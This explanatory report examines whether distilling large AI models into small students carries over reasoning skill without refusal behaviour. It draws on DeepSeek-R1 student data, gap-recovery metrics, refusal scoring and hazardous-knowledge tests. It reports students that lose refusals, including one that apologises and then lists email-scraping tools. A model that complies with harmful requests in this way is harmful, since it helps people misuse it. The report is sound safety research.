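# Whether Distilling Frontier AI Models into Small Ones Transfers Capability without Safety Behavior

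## What distillation is, and how transfer is measured

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The name goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used the method to compress ten speech-recognition networks into one. Developers now apply it to language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Much-tested examples are the six students that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside their teacher, the reasoning model R1.

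Developers train strong models to refuse harmful requests as well as to solve problems, and it is not obvious whether a student model learns both from its teacher. A student imitates whatever its training data shows, so it could copy refusals as readily as proofs. But the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns of copies that reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The outcome depends largely on what the teacher's outputs contain and what the student was like before distillation.

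### Three kinds of distillation

To see how the methods differ, suppose someone asks a teacher model how to break into a neighbor's house, and the teacher answers with three tokens: "I", "can't", "help". At the first position, the teacher gives "I" a probability of 70%, "Sure" 25% and "First" 5%. The untrained student gives "I" 20%, "Sure" 70% and "First" 10%.

**Output distillation** uses only the text. The student trains on the teacher's answer exactly as it would on text by a person, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the cross-entropy:

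loss = −Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, cₜ is the request plus all the tokens before that position, and S is the probability the student assigns. If the student assigns the three tokens probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, the loss is about 2.5, and training lowers the loss by raising all three probabilities. The text doesn't show that the teacher had a one in four chance of opening with "Sure".

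In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) ran a machine translation teacher over the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those translations. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality, even though, for German to English, the top translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

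**Logit distillation** hands over the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

loss = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) log [T(v | cₜ) ÷ S(v | cₜ)]

T is the teacher's probability, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. At the first position of the example, this is 0.58, and it reaches zero only when the student also gives "Sure" a probability of 25%. Such a student learns both to refuse and how close the teacher came to not refusing. Hinton and colleagues saw the method's value in the probabilities of less likely outputs. An image classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it does so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot, and those ratios describe how the teacher generalizes.

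The two methods have much the same aim but differ in how much information each example provides. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so with enough of it the student approaches the same target. The choice of method often depends on access. An outsider who queries a commercial service may get only text, while a developer distilling its own model can read the probabilities.

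**On-policy distillation** changes who writes. A student trained on the teacher's text has practiced only in contexts that the teacher produced, but in use it continues its own text, and one early slip can lead it somewhere its training never covered. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, therefore let the student write the answer and used the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. They tried several divergences. A common choice today is the "reverse" KL, which swaps the two models in the formula:

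loss = Σₜ Σᵥ S(v | cₜ) log [S(v | cₜ) ÷ T(v | cₜ)]

The contexts cₜ now come from the student's own answer, which in the example probably begins "Sure", ",", "here". The lightest implementations score only the token the student wrote, so "Sure" draws a penalty of log(0.70 ÷ 0.25), about 1.03. The tokens that follow may draw no penalty if the teacher is just as likely as the student to continue with "here" after "Sure,". In a real example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The penalties fall on the phrases that led to the mistake, and the wrong final answer gets none because by then it was predictable. This suggests that for refusals, much of the correction may fall on a few opening tokens.

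The method is widely used. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose makers use it alongside ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning. But it does not always work better than training on teacher-written text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separately varied who wrote the text and the direction of the KL on three reasoning tasks. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the KL mattered more. Forward KL, the version in the logit formula above, penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favors, and it gave 71–73% under every setting. Reverse KL penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher gives low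 probability, and its results ranged from 35% to 72%.

### Where refusal sits

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given a harmful request, it continues the text, because nobody has yet trained it to follow or decline instructions. Its developer usually trains it to do both, and the result is the instruct version. Refusal here means an instruct model declining a harmful request. This behavior is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too.

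The starting model, which the developer trains to become the student, can be a base model or an instruct version. The choice matters a great deal for safety because an instruct version already refuses some requests, and distillation can weaken that behavior. A base model has few or no refusals to begin with, so any refusals after distillation came mostly from the distillation data.

Many services screen incoming requests or outgoing answers with an external filter, which is separate from the model's weights. When the filter blocks an answer, someone collecting training data receives a stock message or an error. A student could learn the wording of the stock message, but it can't copy the classifier that decides when to send it, because the classifier stays on the company's servers. The filter can help the student only indirectly, by keeping some harmful answers out of the training data. A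 well-behaved service may therefore have a model that is itself rather compliant with harmful requests. Anyone who compares a student with the filtered service will then blame distillation for losing protection that it could not have transferred.

### The share of the gap recovered

A student's raw score says little about transfer, because part of it was there before the distillation. Researchers therefore often report the share of the distance to the teacher that the student has covered:

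gap recovered = (student − starting model) ÷ (teacher − starting model)

Zero means distillation did not change the student's score on that test, and 100% means the student matches the teacher. Fu and colleagues call this measure the gap recovery ratio. In research on strong models that learn from weak ones, the same calculation is called "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues (2023).

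Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of mathematics problems and refuses 10% of a set of harmful requests, while its teacher solves 80% and refuses 95%. After distillation, the student solves 65% and refuses 40%. It has recovered (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 75%, of the gap in mathematics and (40 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or about 35%, of the gap in refusal. Expressing both results as a share of the gap makes these very different tests comparable. In this example, capability transferred much better than safety behavior.

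The share of the gap recovered becomes unreliable when the teacher and the starting model score almost the same. This is common on refusal tests, since both may be instruct models. Suppose the starting model refuses 92 of 100 harmful requests and the teacher 95. A student that refuses 90 has "recovered" −67% of the gap, and one that refuses 96 has recovered 133%. Because the gap is only three refusals, each answer changes the result by 33 percentage points. Chaganti (2026) ran into this instability when distilling a news-tagging model in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, and sensibly reported the plain difference beside every ratio.

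The share of the gap recovered is misleading when the teacher scores below the starting model. A student whose refusal rate falls from 90% to its teacher's 60% has recovered 100% of the gap, a perfect score, even though it has become less safe. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the metric invalid in the equivalent case and leaves the table cell blank, for instance where the weaker model scored 0.894 on a test and the model meant to serve as the ceiling scored 0.891.

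A higher-scoring teacher does not guarantee a positive number either. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and trained it to imitate a larger model from the same family with slightly better scores. The student fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning. It had taken on the teacher's way of reasoning but was still a smaller model.

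### Three comparisons that studies mix up

"Distillation made the model less safe" can mean at least three things, depending on which model the student is compared with. The invented student above refuses 40% of harmful requests. In the same example, the instruct version of its base model refuses 90%.

| Student (40%) against | Difference | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| its teacher (95%) | −55 points | how faithful a copy the student is |
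| its own starting model (10%) | +30 points | what the distillation training changed |
| the instruct version of the same base (90%) | −50 points | what a user gives up by choosing the student over the ordinary release |

All three comparisons are correct, though one has the opposite sign from the other two. Only the comparison with the starting model isolates the effect of distillation. The other two also reflect the fact that this student never had the instruct version's safety training.

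Published work does not always separate these comparisons. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's six students on a Chinese safety benchmark and presented the matching instruct versions as the models "before" distillation. On multiple-choice questions about risky content, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 70.0% and the 7B student 66.5%, which they read as a decline. But according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), the 7B student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 8B student from Llama-3.1-8B, not from the instruct versions of those models. The 3.5-point difference is a fair estimate of what someone loses on this test by switching from the 7B instruct model to the student, but it doesn't show whether distillation raised or lowered the score.

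When the starting model is already an instruct version, two of the comparisons become the same, which removes the confusion. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) set up their experiments this way in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using small Llama, Gemma and Qwen instruct models as students and larger instruct models from the same families as teachers. They compared each student with the same model before distillation. The cause of a drop in refusals is still ambiguous in this setup, because any further training might weaken refusals, with or without a teacher. Their loss weighted the data set's reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally, so they also trained students on the reference answers alone.

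### Scoring refusals

To test refusal, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a classifier or a second language model judge each answer. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the percentage of answers judged harmful, so lower is safer. Some judges grade more finely. StrongREJECT, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its help was.

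Judging whether a response is harmful requires reading past its opening words. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) records a student model, partway through training, that answered a request for email-scraping tools with "I'm sorry" and then described some popular ones. The classifier marked the answer harmful, but a simple search for refusal phrases could have counted it as a refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) used such a search on responses to 805 harmless instructions, but for its teacher model it added a language-model judge to correct both responses wrongly counted as refusals and refusals the search had missed.

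A safety test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained a small Qwen3 student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful and half benign, with a teacher that refused 17.5% of the benign ones. Under a form of on-policy distillation that scores the answer as a whole, the student learned to refuse nearly all of both halves, which would have looked like a success if only the harmful half had been tested. They attribute this to refusals being short and formulaic. Once a refusal has begun, the student's predictions match the teacher's for nearly everything that follows, and the training rewards that match. Helpful answers leave far more room for the two to differ. Correcting the student token by token avoided the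 problem and moved both refusal rates toward the teacher's.

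## How the DeepSeek-R1 students were trained, and how much reasoning they gained

DeepSeek made its six students by output distillation alone, training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 written examples. The students got no reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes the recipe in its supplements. The details matter for safety as much as for reasoning, because they leave very little room for refusals in the data.

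### Mostly mathematics and code

DeepSeek published the number of examples in each domain and their average length. Multiplying the two gives each domain's share of the text.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
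| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | | 5,355 | |

For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several responses from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, compare the response with a reference answer. It also threw out reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Because of this filtering, the students trained on better responses than their teacher produced on average.

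A published example shows what the students had to imitate. The problem is to find the one whole number n for which the smallest possible value of a certain sum of square roots is also a whole number. In the reasoning trace, the model treats each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, tries calculus, and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289) for the minimum. It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps, and factors 289 to find n = 12. A short solution follows the trace. The students trained on every token of both, including the doubts and the rechecking.

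The general examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and questions about the model's own identity. DeepSeek took some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. For some tasks, it had DeepSeek-V3 write a reasoning trace before the answer, but not for greetings such as "hello". In the text, DeepSeek rounds the split to 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The 200,000 include some software engineering examples, which the table probably counts as code.

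General data is thus 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. If the trainer averages the loss over tokens, the general examples supply about 6% of the training signal, compared with 22% if every example counted equally. Refusals can only be a fraction of the general data. DeepSeek doesn't say how many there are, and none of the general categories it names is about safety. If 10,000 of the general examples were refusals of 200 tokens each, which seems a generous guess, they would make up 1.2% of all examples and 0.05% of all tokens.

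### The data came before R1's safety training

DeepSeek built R1 in stages, and it took the students' data from the middle of the process:

1. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, with RL alone, rewarding correct answers and a set format. The result, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition but was hard to read and switched between languages.
2. It gathered thousands of correct R1-Zero traces, had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational style, and trained the base model on them.
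3. It put this model through a first RL stage, using only problems whose answers fixed rules could check, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. It sampled the reasoning data from the model that came out of step 3, added the general data, and trained the base model afresh on the combined set. It used the same set for the six students.
5. It put its own model through a second RL stage, and the result was R1.

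Safety training came in step 5. For this, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model, a separate model that scores responses, on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. Step 5 ran for 1,700 training steps, and DeepSeek used general requests and the learned reward models only in the last 400.

The students are therefore closer to siblings of the model from step 4 than to copies of R1. R1 was trained with the safety reward model only after this data was generated, so the data doesn't reflect anything R1 learned from it. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek describes the 800,000 samples more loosely as "generated with DeepSeek-R1". The supplement is more reliable because it names the checkpoint, and the looser passage refers readers to it for details.

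The choice of prompts probably did more than the timing of the sampling to keep safety behavior out of the reasoning data. Had DeepSeek waited and sampled the same problems from the finished R1, the data would still have held hardly any refusals, because algebra problems give a model no reason to refuse. Any safety behavior that did reach the students more likely came through the general data, which largely reflected DeepSeek-V3's behavior.

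The early checkpoint from step 3 was only slightly worse at reasoning than the finished R1. It scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, while R1 scored 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the checkpoint scored 70.7% and R1 scored 71.5%.

### Five base models and one instruct version

DeepSeek trained each student for two to three passes over the data, with examples of up to 32,768 tokens. It used higher learning rates for the smaller models. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters (individual weights). LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems, and all scores are percentages.

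| Student | Starting model | Type | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
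| R1 itself | DeepSeek-V3-Base | base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Only the 70B student started with safety training that distillation could weaken. For the other five, the 800,000 examples were their only training in following or declining requests, because DeepSeek added no RL stage afterward. It omitted RL to show what distillation could do by itself, and acknowledged that RL could have raised the students' scores substantially.

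Sources differ on which base model the 8B student was trained from. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA's service, lists the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek lists plain Llama-3.1-8B, and it is the better source because it trained the model.

### How much of the gap they closed

The smallest student, with 1.5B parameters, shows how uneven the gains were. On AIME 2024 it solved 28.9% of the problems, about three times the 9.3% solved by GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from May 2024 that does not write long traces. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8%, which is 8.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. R1's margin over guessing was 46.5 points, more than five times as large.

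Calculating the gap recovered also requires the starting models' scores, which DeepSeek did not publish. For the 70B student another source fills the hole. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its own family of reasoning models, lists scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on three of the same tests:

| Test | Starting model | 70B student | R1 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 79.8 | 82% |
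| MATH-500 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 65.2 | 71.5 | 70% |

So imitating text was enough to close most of the gap with a 671-billion-parameter teacher. The student closed even more of the gap with the checkpoint that wrote the reasoning data, recovering 92% of it on AIME, 94% on MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) and 73% on GPQA.

These percentages are imprecise because the scores come from two laboratories and the tests are noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of the 32B student on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The lowest run scored 60.0% and the highest 80.0%, a difference of six problems. DeepSeek averaged 64 responses per problem, which removes most of this noise. But the scores still depend on which 30 problems are on the test, so the table gives no good reason to rank the 32B student above the 70B.

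Differences in set-up also affect scores. The 32B student averaged about 67.5% on GPQA Diamond over those repeated runs, while DeepSeek had reported 62.1%. If the 70B student's score shifted by five points, the share of the GPQA gap it recovered would move from 70% to either 46% or 94%. Its share of the AIME gap would move by only nine points, because that gap is much wider. The finding that the student recovered most of the mathematics gap is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence only suggests that it recovered a smaller share of the science gap.

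The test problems, or close variants, may also have leaked into training. DeepSeek took its mathematics training data from competitions before 2023 and removed passages that overlapped with test questions, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after the students' release. In NVIDIA's table, the 70B student scores 55.0% on it and the starting model 6.7%, a gain of 48 points, which is too large for leaked problems to explain. Both models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, but the gain there was slightly smaller, at 44 points.

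The students seem to trail R1 on AIME largely because they are less reliable. DeepSeek also had each model answer every problem 64 times and took the most common answer. R1 rose to 86.7%, and the 70B student matched it. The 7B student rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, one problem short of R1, though it was wrong far more often than R1 on a single attempt.

The 70B student also got worse at some things. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit, it scored 85.1%, compared with 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers, the score fell from 72.9 to 65.4. NVIDIA saw the same thing when it trained its own models on reasoning traces, and ran a separate round of RL to restore instruction-following. Neither test measures safety, but both measure habits that an instruct model learns after pretraining,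 as it does refusal, and a few passes over mathematics and code weakened some of these habits.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

R1 learned to reason through RL, so DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do the same without a teacher. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the 32B student, with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems.

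| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Both versions began from the same weights, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons in the paper. But it covers only two particular training recipes, and a better RL recipe might have narrowed the difference.

RL helped smaller models even less. In DeepSeek's early trials with a 7B model and a 16B one, responses grew longer but repetitive, with no meaningful gain on AIME. But another 7B model, Qwen2-Math-7B, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruct version. Its pretraining on mathematics may be why RL worked, since RL can only reward a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one.

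The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer method, on-policy distillation. It started with an 8B student that had already been through ordinary distillation and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the student's score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

The Qwen team also measured the share of problems the student could solve at least once in 64 attempts. RL left this at 90.0%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. The team took this as evidence that a stronger teacher helps. This is plausible, since RL works with what the model already writes, while a teacher can show it something new. But the evidence is slight, because the test has only 30 problems and the increase amounts to one of them.

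Distillation looks this cheap partly because someone else has already paid to train the teacher. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU hours creating the training examples, which it valued at $10,000. Training R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000 hours, or $284,000, on top of the cost of pretraining the base model. A laboratory that distills from an existing model avoids nearly all of these costs.

The teacher can also limit how well a student reasons. Supervised training on reasoning traces from R1 and other teachers brought NVIDIA's largest Llama-Nemotron model, with 253 billion parameters, close to R1 but not past it. To surpass R1, NVIDIA added RL, which took about 140,000 GPU hours. In NVIDIA's report, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored 79.5% on AIME 2024, practically level with R1. It has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek's 32B student, so a model's size alone doesn't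 set the limit at this level.

### Why imitation had seemed a dead end

In 2023, the evidence on copying a stronger model was discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. These models picked up its style and persona and became better at following instructions, but improved much less at factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the shortfall because the answers sounded right. At the time, these results were taken to mean that a company with a strong pretrained model had little to fear from imitators, and that anyone who wanted a better open model should improve pretraining.

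The R1 students closed most of a wide gap in the same areas where earlier imitation had fallen short. Several things had changed at once. The starting models were much stronger than the LLaMA models of 2023, and two of them specialized in mathematics. DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers. The training text also now included the reasoning as well as the answer, with thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections.

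No experiment separates these changes cleanly, but NVIDIA's models give some idea of how much the traces matter. An instruction turns "detailed thinking" on or off without changing the weights. After supervised training, the smallest model scored 62.5% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 3.3% with it off. On MATH-500, it scored 94.4% with thinking on and 38.0% with it off. The latter is below the 50.4% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size with no such training. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of thinking, because NVIDIA had also trained the model to answer briefly when thinking was off. Even so, the model's gains in mathematics evidently depended on working through problems at length, and its quick answers had not improved.

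This makes the old result and the new one easier to reconcile. A long trace is in a sense a style, a pattern of attempts, doubts and checks, and imitation was always good at copying style. In mathematics and programming, this pattern produces correct answers if the starting model already has enough knowledge to carry out the steps. It helps less when the model lacks a fact. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond, which requires knowledge of science as well as reasoning, fits this account, but the scores are noisy, so it is weak evidence.

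If persona and manner are easy to copy, as the 2023 finding suggests, then refusal should be among the easiest behaviors to copy, since models often decline harmful requests with a stock sentence. When a student fails to refuse, the cause is probably not a limit of imitation, so the first thing to check is whether its training data contained refusals.

### Students too small for long traces

Long traces do seem to stop helping reliably below a certain model size. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. These models learned better from a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers, than from either kind alone. Later work has mostly agreed. *Where Do Distilled Students Store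 Thinking?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which small students learned better from short solutions, lost accuracy sharply after even a little training on long ones, and did not always gain from the strongest teacher.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student looks like a counterexample, since it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training only on R1-style data. Its score may be due to a starting model that specialized in mathematics and to the amount of training, which covered 800,000 examples two or three times over. NVIDIA found that repeated passes over the data improved results, particularly for smaller models. A small student may therefore need far more training before long traces help, and a study with a modest data set could easily stop while the traces are still hurting performance. The 1.5B student might also have done better if trained on shorter solutions, which DeepSeek didn't try.

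Some of the improvement in small students comes from learning to finish their answers. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on GPQA Diamond without long traces. Before distillation, every student that had only been pretrained scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and these students often reached the length limit without giving an answer. Distillation raised scores at all three sizes, but only the 4B student ended above chance. The two smaller students learned to give more answers, but their scores are not evidence that they learned any science.

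The same problem affects any gap measured from a base model. If the base model scores low because it doesn't stop or mark its answer, a student can recover much of the gap just by learning to do both. This is less of a problem for the 70B student's figures because that student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already trained to answer questions.

### What small models reach in 2026

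By late 2026 the R1 students are well behind other open models of their size. Developers of small models publish less about their training than DeepSeek did, so it is harder to tell what distillation contributed. Google trained its Gemma 3 models with distillation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training for their successors, with an added mode in which the model writes a reasoning trace, so it is reasonable to treat Gemma 4 as at least partly distilled.

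| Model (effective size) | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (4.5B) | 58.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (2.3B) | 43.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 20.8 |

These models and the R1 students were both tested on GPQA Diamond. The 12B model beats R1 itself, which scored 71.5%. The E4B model, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, is level with DeepSeek's 14B student at 59.1%. These models' AIME scores are from a newer edition of the competition, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores.

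Other developers report similar progress. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's small model of December 2025 scored 89.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 55.0% for the 70B R1 student. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen reports 82.5% for its Qwen3.5-9B and 79.1% for Qwen3.5-4B. R1 scored 84.0%. logdew's blog post *The Qwen3.5 Small Series Shock* describes both Qwen models as students of the company's 397B flagship, but secondary accounts conflict on this. In November 2026 Thinking Machines released a newer small model, Inkling 2 Mini, which is open and runs on a laptop, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*.

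None of this isolates the effect of distillation, because pretraining data, model design and RL all changed as well. But it does mean the R1 students' scores are no guide to what a small model can do now. Size still matters among the smallest models. Gemma 4's E4B model scores 20 points lower than its 12B model on GPQA Diamond and 35 points lower on AIME 2026.

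## Whether hazardous knowledge passes to the student

Training on mathematics and code probably makes a student better at using hazardous knowledge it already has, without teaching it much new. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have rarely given a student and its starting model the same test of hazardous knowledge, and the clearest results come from related fields such as medicine and defensive cybersecurity.

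### Facts, skill and willingness

A student model can become more useful to someone with bad intentions by learning new facts, gaining skill, or becoming more willing to help. Suppose a burglar asks it how to open a particular lock. The student may have learned how that lock is built. It may have become better at working out which part would give way, using what it already knew about locks. Or it may have stopped refusing such requests. Only learning the new fact requires the teacher's text to mention the lock.

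In output distillation, the student learns facts mainly when they appear in the teacher's text, and a proof or a sorting program contains no facts about viruses. The science examples and factual questions in DeepSeek's data probably passed on some facts. But the reasoning traces mostly trained the student to make attempts and check them, a pattern it can apply to any subject it has learned something about.

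Facts and skill are hard to separate in practice, because a fact that a model fails to recall looks the same on a test as one it never learned. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measured the share of a model's reasoning steps in which the stated facts agreed with medical textbooks. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was 49.7% before any medical training, 63.4% after supervised training on medical examples, and 60.2% after RL alone. RL rewards good answers but doesn't give the model reference text to learn from, so most of the 10-point rise from RL probably came from better use of facts the model already had.

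A model can also give more helpful answers to harmful requests without gaining knowledge, if it stops refusing to give answers it could already produce. The R1 students' more helpful answers to such requests are therefore not in themselves evidence that these students gained knowledge.

### What the tests can detect

The best-known test in this area is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cover knowledge close to weapons work but harmless in itself. A high score can partly reflect good guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They excluded from their own experiments every question that three other language models could answer from the options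 alone. A student that has learned to compare the options might score higher on the full test without knowing any more biology.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers more specialized expertise. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) groups it with tests of formal and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that laboratory work requires.

Refusals can lower the scores on such tests. On two of Meta's own biology tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 3–4% of the questions, and in hacking challenges it sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task. If distillation removed refusals like these, scores would rise without any change in knowledge.

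A knowledge score is also a poor guide to practical ability. The four open models that Meta compared answered 61–71% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. None of them fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta described the weaknesses and the necessary steps to them. This result doesn't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Published scores of distilled students

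*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, June 2025) reported WMDP scores of 61.8% for the 8B R1 student and 75.7% for the 14B. Both are far above chance, so the students evidently know a good deal of the material. It is much harder to say whether they learned any of it from DeepSeek's data.

The nearest published comparison for the 8B student is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 72.4% on the biology questions in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. The student scored about 11 points lower, but it started from the base model, not the instruct version, and the two groups tested differently. Wang and colleagues also measured 38.9% for this student on GPQA Diamond, ten points below DeepSeek's own figure, so their WMDP score may be too low as well. The difference is weak evidence that distillation removed knowledge, and it doesn't suggest that distillation added any.

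The comparison for the 14B student is closer to a proper before-and-after test, because Wang and colleagues charted its WMDP accuracy beside that of its actual starting model, Qwen2.5-14B. But they used the chart to study knowledge removal and did not discuss what distillation had changed.

No one appears to have published WMDP scores for an R1 student and its starting model measured under the same conditions, or Virology Capabilities Test scores for any of the six students. Without those scores, the share of the gap recovered on either test can't be calculated.

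Cybersecurity offers a better comparison, with a newer student. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8B model from Cisco. The team started from a base model that had extra pretraining on cybersecurity text, then trained it on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then with RL. They compared it with an instruct version of the same base model that answers without a reasoning trace. The scores are percentages.

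| Test | Main demand | Instruct version | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecBench | broad knowledge | 74.4 | 72.5 | −1.9 |
| CyberMetric | knowledge of standards | 84.7 | 84.3 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Security | broad knowledge | 77.0 | 78.2 | +1.2 |
| SecEval | broad knowledge | 82.9 | 84.8 | +1.9 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | knowledge of threats | 65.0 | 69.1 | +4.1 |
| CTIBench-VSP | rating a flaw's severity | 84.0 | 85.6 | +1.6 |
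| CTI-Reasoning | reasoning in several steps | 36.4 | 41.1 | +4.7 |
| CTIBench-RCM | classifying flaws | 70.4 | 75.3 | +4.9 |
| CWE-Prediction | classifying recent flaws | 61.6 | 70.4 | +8.8 |
| CTIBench-ATE | identifying attack techniques | 35.8 | 49.1 | +13.3 |

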